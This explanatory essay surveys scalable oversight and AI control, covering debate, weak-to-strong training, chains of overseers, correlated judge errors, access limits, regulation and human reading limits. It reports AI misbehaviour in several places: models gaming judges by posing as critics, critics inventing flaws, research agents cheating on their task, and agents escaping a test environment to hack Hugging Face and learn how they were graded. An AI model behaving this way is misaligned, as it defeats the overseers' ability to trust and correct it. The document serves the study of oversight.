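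Even in science exams, checking that every step is valid can be the wrong standard. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions that reach the correct result by a shortcut. Suppose a question is meant to test mathematical analysis, and the model finds the number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer must lie. A checker that looks for invalid steps finds none, although the model has not shown the skill in question. AI judges told to look for such shortcuts also tended to miss them on problems the judges could not solve themselves. This weakens the claim that checking is easier, because a checker sometimes has to be nearly good enough to do the work.

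### Critiques and debate

Where no formal check exists, an overseer can at least get help finding faults. In the simplest arrangement, one model does the work, another critiques it, and the overseer checks the faults listed in the critique. Checking an alleged mistake on page 40 is much quicker than reading forty pages to find one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, though the critics also invented some flaws. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

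Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the critic an opponent:

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, each argues for its own answer and attacks the other's.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward at the loser's expense.

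Debate relies on the idea that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one. Its defender has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can verify. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the earlier experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

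The most encouraging recent result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. A model trained against an AI judge tends to learn whatever the judge rewards, whether or not the answer is right, which is known as reward hacking. In this case, the model learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic, and it did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

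Kenton's team then added a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without the critic it fell. This stability probably matters more than the small gain of two points, because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

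But when the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every time through sheer length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic often bluffed against this weaker judge, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply in a further round made up for much of the judge's weakness.

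Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training the models further. They matched five stronger models with five weaker judges on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and asked each judge whether the stronger model's answer was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

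One of the pairs that benefited supports the core claim rather well. The judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, against 62.5% for the model it was judging, but the judge's score rose by 14 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may be enough. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both kinds of task have answers that a computer can verify.

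Debate also helps human judges, though their accuracy starts low. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, roughly half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, whereas a single consultant brought no improvement. Debate therefore helped correct false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time, which is too often to rely on them.

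In the same study, debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. The best format also seems to depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this format did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judges but somewhat worse with the stronger ones.

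Early hopes for debate drew heavily on a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, in which debaters argued about a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, as Elasky and colleagues note, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Overseers of an advanced AI system will sometimes lack information and sometimes lack the skill to evaluate it, and debate has so far been more dependable at supplying missing information than at making up for missing skill.

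### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critiques and debates help an overseer judge one answer at a time. Another approach is to train the strong model on the overseer's judgements, mistakes included, in the hope that it will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes. A fluent French speaker can see from a beginner's answers that the exercise is to put verbs into the past tense, and will not repeat the beginner's mistakes. Similarly, a strong model may already know how to do a task and need the overseer's judgements only to identify it.

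Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2023, under the name weak-to-strong generalization. A small model stands in for the human overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

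The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

which is 0 if the large model only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the weak supervisors were right 79.2% of the time. The large models that learned from them were right 82.5% of the time, and the large models that learned from correct answers were right 86.3% of the time. Learning from the weak supervisors therefore closed 3.3 of the 7.1 percentage points, or about 46% of the gap, between the supervisors and the large models that learned from correct answers.

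In 2026 AI agents greatly improved on this method, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, though the agents had not developed it on those tasks. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, they found no clear improvement.

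The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to assess to see which ones worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Their task was easier than an overseer's would be, because they already had the correct answers needed to score the model. Someone supervising a system far beyond human ability would not have those answers and could not calculate the score. Anthropic itself warns that the ideas of AI systems doing research could become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

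The French speaker in the comparison already knows French. Similarly, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that success with scarce or unreliable feedback depended mostly on what a model had learned beforehand. Some models quickly reached the maximum reward with reasoning that did not support their answers, and more training of the same kind was unlikely to help. Weak supervision may therefore work better for bringing out a skill than for giving a model a new aim. A strong model could also learn to predict what its overseer will believe, including the overseer's mistakes, since that would earn at least as much reward as learning the truth.

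### Chains of overseers

No person could directly check an AI system vastly more capable than people are, but perhaps a person could check one that was slightly more capable. Once people trusted that system, it could check a slightly more capable one, and so on.

The most detailed attempt to calculate how well this would work is Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader, and rate both with the Elo system from chess. If $E_O$ is the overseer's rating in a particular game and $E_E$ the evader's, the overseer wins with probability

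$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_E - E_O)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The researchers had many pairs of models play four games and gave each model one rating as overseer and one as evader. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able to play at all, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn, as happens in noughts and crosses. The steepness of the rise varied widely between games and between the two roles. The last column below gives the estimated success of the best possible chain of overseers against a system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

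| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who defends the truth | Overseers improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Evaders improve much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, evaders do not | 9.4% |

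Debate appears to have a far higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates in all the games are lower against still stronger systems.

Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage in the game. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game in either role, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an evader of the same general ability. If the evader's general ability is 800 points higher, the two are evenly matched and a single check succeeds half the time. In a chain of four checks, each covering 200 points of that gap, the overseer has a 600-point advantage at every step. Each check then succeeds 96.9% of the time, and all four succeed with probability $0.969^4 \approx 0.88$.

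If the overseer starts with no advantage, a chain of overseers is less likely to succeed than a single check. A single check across a gap of 400 points succeeds about 9% of the time. Four checks across 100 points each succeed 36% of the time, so all four succeed less than 2% of the time. The claim that checking is easier must therefore be true at every link in the chain. If it is false for a task such as finding hidden flaws in code, adding overseers makes oversight less likely to succeed.

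The percentages deserve little weight. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old, they evaded oversight only because their instructions told them to, and the escape was role-played in a story. The backdoor results are also less bleak than the table suggests, because more capable evaders won mostly by writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. However, the calculation optimistically multiplies the probabilities as if each check fails independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real checks may depend on each other.

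### When overseer and overseen share the same faults

The most serious objection to relying on AI overseers is that they may have the same blind spots as the systems they check, because both learn from much the same text and often come from the same company. An error that the overseers would also make can then pass every check at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Measuring this takes some care, because accurate models agree often in any case. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of questions by chance. A standard measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance,

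$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two models in the example agreed on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two models count as alike only if they give the same wrong answer, not merely if both are wrong.

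In one study, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, AI overseers will become less independent of the models they oversee as people rely on them more.

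Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a specialised judging model with three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On 83 questions that the specialised model got confidently wrong, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which is most suspect when every judge disagrees with it in the same way.

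Adding more judges does not help much either. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three scored 0.06 percentage points higher than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different model families were still not independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

Differences between models help where they exist. Goel's team found that a strong model learned more from a weak teacher whose errors differed from its own. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a question before deciding. When the judges were all alike, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true. But no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy as a group, whereas a weighted vote raised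 the group accuracy of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. People make different errors from AI judges, which is a reason to keep some people involved even where AI judges are more accurate on average.

AI systems could also side with each other on purpose. Two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, especially if they are copies of one model with a shared aim. Supporters of debate answer that opposed rewards discourage cooperation, and the DeepMind experiment, in which one model played both solver and critic, provides some evidence for this. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned rewards only when the judge rejected a solution, so by late in training it rarely conceded. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

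This shows that rewards can override an instruction, but an aim that a model acquired in earlier training might be harder to dislodge. Rewards also work only as well as the judge that assigns them. With the weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead continued to report nonexistent errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them.

A more practical answer is to test overseers before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues propose checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers could also plant known faults in a system's work and choose overseers that catch the ones the system misses. Such tests cover only faults that people know how to plant, and they are least informative about work that no human understands.

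Formal checking avoids most of this difficulty because a proof checker like Lean applies fixed rules instead of learning from the same text as the models. Developers could shift more work into forms that a proof checker can handle. For instance, they could require an AI system that writes critical software to prove that the software never accesses certain files. Somebody would still have to choose those files, and an AI system that helped choose them might overlook the same ones as the AI that wrote the code.

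## The view that control rests on restricted access and institutions

Some safeguards don't require any human or AI to judge what an AI system is doing. An agent with no route to a company's bank account cannot empty it, however clever it is and whatever its goals. Banks restrict their own staff in the same way. A cashier cannot open the vault alone, even if the cashier is smarter than the branch manager and the manager has no idea what the cashier is thinking. Supporters of this approach want to control AI mainly through limits on what a system can reach, backed by audits, liability and regulation. They can accept AI systems that are much more capable than their overseers, as long as the limits hold.

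### Intelligence and power

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can and should stay in control of it. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, and they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

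Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to modify one's environment. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to measure on a single scale. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as one of those tools, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI, and doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

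In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a catastrophe requires a capable system to gain great power and then use it against people's interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing it from gaining power, though they too expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely.

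Proponents of this view have little faith in the most obvious form of control, in which a person approves every action. This is so slow that either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring software can alert a person only when the system departs from its expected behaviour. A circuit breaker halts the system automatically when some measure crosses a threshold, as stock exchanges do when prices plunge. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a late correction still helps. When a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools do the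 fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

Some of their predictions now look wrong. They expected AI to surpass people by as much as it does in chess in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, but it has since done so in mathematics. This hardly weakens their case for control, because mathematicians can use a proof checker to verify proofs they cannot follow. A bigger problem is that some capabilities are themselves a way to gain power. For example, an agent that is good at finding software flaws can obtain access that nobody gave it.

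### Why they doubt a sudden takeoff

Restrictions and institutions take time to build, and a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for society to adapt, would not leave enough of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives several reasons to expect a slower process. After someone invents a better AI method, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity, because the gains came only after owners had redesigned the layout around production lines.

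Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Failures also make hospitals cautious. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

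Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. They argued that even if it did so quickly, the risks would come mainly from deployment, which would remain slow. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it. This exception covers most of what worries people who expect such a discontinuity within a year or two.

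### How the incidents of 2026 changed the argument

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents were investigating a grading check that OpenAI never ran. Monitors that read the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had also seen models escape their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

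Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest piece on safety since the original essay. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

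The last of these concessions is the most damaging, because the original argument relied on slow adoption to give society time. A lab can run a dangerous model on the day it finishes training, before any customer has adopted it.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their position on technical research. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their critic oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, considers technical progress on alignment urgent and suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem. They call for research into better methods, for tools that put known methods into practice, and for changes inside companies so that staff use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can then keep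 pace with capabilities.

They still think that extra investment in control does more good than extra investment in alignment. They regard the Hugging Face incident as primarily a security failure, because known methods of control would have prevented it. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which supports their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still minor. In October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), Narayanan was still defending the comparison with earlier technological revolutions.

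OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company initially understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard.

Both accounts can be right. Adequate isolation would have held the agents whatever their aims, but their aims affect how strong the isolation has to be. Agents that look for a way out whenever a task is difficult will test every barrier many times. Visible traces are also less reassuring than they seem, because an agent that hid its traces well would not appear among the known incidents.

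### What to restrict, and an example

Stix and colleagues offer a practical way to decide on restrictions. They set aside a model's capabilities and tendencies, because nobody yet understands well enough how these contribute to loss of control. Their framework covers what the people deploying the system can decide:

- **Deployment context** is the job a system does and the environment in which it does it. Deployers should ask whether the stakes are high, as in military use, critical infrastructure or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
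- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world, such as tools, accounts and network connections. Deployers should ask whether the task needs each one, and work out everything that it makes possible.
- **Permissions** are what a system may do with its affordances. An email account is an affordance, and authority to send messages from it without approval is a permission. Deployers should grant the minimum that the task requires.

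Consider a manufacturer that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. It receives 100 invoices a day. Eighty are for less than €2,000 and average €500, so the agent pays out about €40,000 a day without asking anyone. An employee approves the other twenty, which the company pays from its main account. The agent's own account contains €250,000 at the start of each week, and the bank lets no more than €50,000 a day leave it. If the agent starts paying money to the wrong people and someone stops it $d$ working days later in the same week, the loss is at most

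$$L = \min(B,\; C \times d)$$

where $B$ is the balance and $C$ the daily limit. After two days the company has lost at most €100,000. If nobody notices all week, it has lost at most €250,000. The formula contains nothing about the agent's intelligence or its reasons. It does assume that the bank enforces the limit and that the agent cannot change it.

Other restrictions remove other harms:

| Restriction | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
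|---|---|---|
| Context: a separate account for small invoices | Loss of wages or reserves | Loss of that account's balance |
| Affordance: no email or web access | Sending company records out by those routes | Information hidden in payment references |
| Affordance: read-only access to the company's books | Altering the books to hide a mistake | Wrong payments that look ordinary |
| Permission: payments only to a list of suppliers that the agent cannot edit | Paying an invented supplier | Overpaying a real one |
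| Permission: a one-day delay before money leaves | Payments that nobody has a chance to cancel | Errors that nobody looks for in time |

The same limits apply whether the cause is a software bug, a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, or an agent pursuing its own aim, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know which it is facing.

Limits on what an agent can do offer little protection, however, when it fails to act. If it doesn't pay for a vital component, the production line may stop despite a spending cap. People can also undo the restrictions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, and an agent could give a busy treasurer a plausible reason to add a new supplier to the list. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that helps here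 because it models the people, the organisation and the technology as one control structure. An analyst using it would examine the treasurer as well as the agent, and might recommend that the person who edits the supplier list should not also be able to raise the spending limit.

A very capable agent might also find a flaw in the bank's software and gain an affordance that nobody had listed, in which case the calculation above would no longer hold. Restrictions therefore protect best against systems that are not much better at breaking into computers than the defenders are at securing them.

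### What laws and governments ask for

Somebody has to set these limits, watch how the system behaves within them and step in when necessary. For high-risk uses, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
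- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

This requires much less than an explanation of each decision. An overseer can know that a recruitment system handles career breaks badly without knowing why it rejected a particular candidate. In addition, Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

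These duties do not apply yet. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, they will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts (originally 2 August 2027). Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the manufacturer in the example would probably not have these duties even then.

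The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate the model against that standard, and add safeguards or hold the model back if it fails. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report.

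OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only internally, and Constantin reports that the European rules may not cover that model.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft rules for its own models rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's agents did. But a code of conduct restricts a model only if training makes the model follow it, so unlike a bank's spending limit, it depends on alignment. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

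On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he warned that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Narayanan makes an exception for this discontinuity. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks would probably matter most, because governments can easily agree that humans should control AI without agreeing on how to verify that they do.

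### The pressure to widen access

Under the manufacturer's limits, an employee has to review the twenty larger invoices each day, which takes two hours if each one takes six minutes. If the company let the agent pay anything below €20,000, only two invoices would need review, saving almost two hours a day. But if the eighteen extra invoices average €7,000, the agent would pay out €166,000 on an ordinary day, and the daily limit would have to rise from €50,000 to perhaps €180,000. The company would see the saving immediately, but would see any losses from the higher limit only if something went wrong. A competitor that has already made the change may also be able to charge less.

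Stix and colleagues expect the same to happen across society. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become more capable, and companies and governments have growing economic and strategic reasons to use them in complex, high-stakes work.
2. To do this work, the systems receive broader affordances and permissions.
3. Society eventually reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could obtain for themselves, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it.
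4. The trigger may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Even if researchers solved alignment, they could not guarantee that malfunctions never occur.
5. It is therefore highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of loss of control.

The state of vulnerability is a risk factor in the strict sense, because nothing has gone wrong yet when society enters it. Whether disaster eventually follows depends on how the danger changes over time. If the chance of a serious trigger stays at 2% a year, one becomes more likely than not within 35 years. If it starts at 2% and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 4%. Stix and colleagues do not think disaster is inevitable. They want society to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through threat modelling, rules on acceptable uses, testing, monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans. Those safeguards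 would have to improve for as long as the systems and their access keep growing.

In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise, and that a company has little reason to restrict its models if its competitors do not.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known remedies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies cut corners on safety at other people's expense until regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. Carelessness can also be bad for business. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. With social media, however, regulators were slow, and researchers still disagree about which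 harms the platforms caused. Regulation works best when an accident is visible and its cause is clear, as in a car crash. Gradual or hidden harm from AI would be more like the harm from social media. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to move quickly may be strongest.

Liability requires someone to hold responsible. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who concentrate on a "rogue" model's behaviour risk making the company's defence for it, and that they should instead examine how managers designed and ran the test. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face incident. Large penalties would give other labs a reason to keep their monitors running, even if the monitors slow their work.

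### Reviewers who cannot act

A company can formally satisfy a duty of human oversight by naming a reviewer who has no realistic chance of stopping anything. Suppose the manufacturer's suppliers also begin to use agents, and the number of invoices that need approval rises from 20 to 200 a day. If the reviewer still has only two hours, that leaves 36 seconds for each invoice. The reviewer may also see only a summary written by the agent, and may need a manager's consent to hold up a payment. Few would expect careful decisions under these conditions, though how well people actually perform is an empirical question.

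Supporters of this view can answer that they never relied on a person checking everything. The company could cap the number of approvals per day, so that payments wait when the reviewer runs out of time. It could also show the reviewer the original invoice and delivery note, and give one person authority to stop payments without asking. For high-risk systems, Article 26 already requires that reviewers have the necessary authority and support. But late payments annoy suppliers, and a company under pressure will be tempted to hurry the reviewer or raise the cap.

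More information would not always help. In late May, OpenAI's staff had a warning and the power to stop the evaluation, but they let it run. A circuit breaker would have changed the default. If a test halts automatically whenever an agent leaves its isolated environment, a named person has to decide to restart it. This rule doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning, but it does require a reliable way to detect that the agent has got out.

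## Whether people can keep up with the speed and volume of AI work

Spending limits, approval rules and legal duties of oversight leave some decisions to people. The number they can handle well depends on how quickly they take in and judge information, and on how much an AI system gives them to judge. Researchers have measured both, but in units that are hard to compare.

### Human and machine limits

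*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300. These are speeds for ordinary reading, and people looking for mistakes will usually be slower.

People can also hold only about three or four items at once in working memory, which keeps information available while they use it, as Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) note in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. A familiar group, such as the letters IBM, can count as one item. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes an experiment in which people could recall around eight digits but only about six words.

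Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated the speed of human behaviour in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their calculation for typing goes as follows:

1. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second.
2. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 characters a second.
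3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit.
4. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second.

People can be about this slow even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise which of about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements the cube was in, or 11.8 bits a second. Some activities are faster, such as reading, which Zheng and Meister put at 28 to 45 bits a second, so the figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough order of magnitude.

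According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This objection matters little for oversight, because reading a log and deciding whether to stop an agent both take deliberate thought.

AI models produce text much faster than people can read it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 writes 62.2 tokens a second, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 2,800 words a minute, or twelve times the speed at which people read. Models can run much faster on special hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for an OpenAI model on chips from Cerebras, Er's employer, and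 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 for a smaller coding model.

Models can also take in far more text at once than people can. A model's context window is the amount of text it can process in a single request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of a million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. A person would need more than 50 hours to read that much. Llama 4 Scout has the largest window in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, at ten million tokens. Whoever runs a model can also start as many copies as the available computing power allows. Hundreds of agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

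### Why the units do not match

A rate in bits per second counts only the choices that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate, because it does not change the text. A rate in tokens per second counts everything a model writes, including polite padding and reasoning that it later abandons.

Claude Fable 5.1 would write at about 230 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's calculation for typing, or 23 times the typist's rate. But such estimates depend heavily on the method. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second, whereas *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found only 13 in English conversation. The main difference is that the later study accounted for context, which makes the next word easier to predict.

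Comparing working memory with a context window is even less exact. A context window is more like the papers on someone's desk than the thoughts in their head. An experienced engineer can treat a whole login system as one item, and remembers years of earlier faults that nobody wrote down. A model may also overlook something in its window.

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 took between 5.5 and 41.8 minutes per benchmark task, depending on the effort level its user set. Much of that time is spent on reasoning that people may not need to read.

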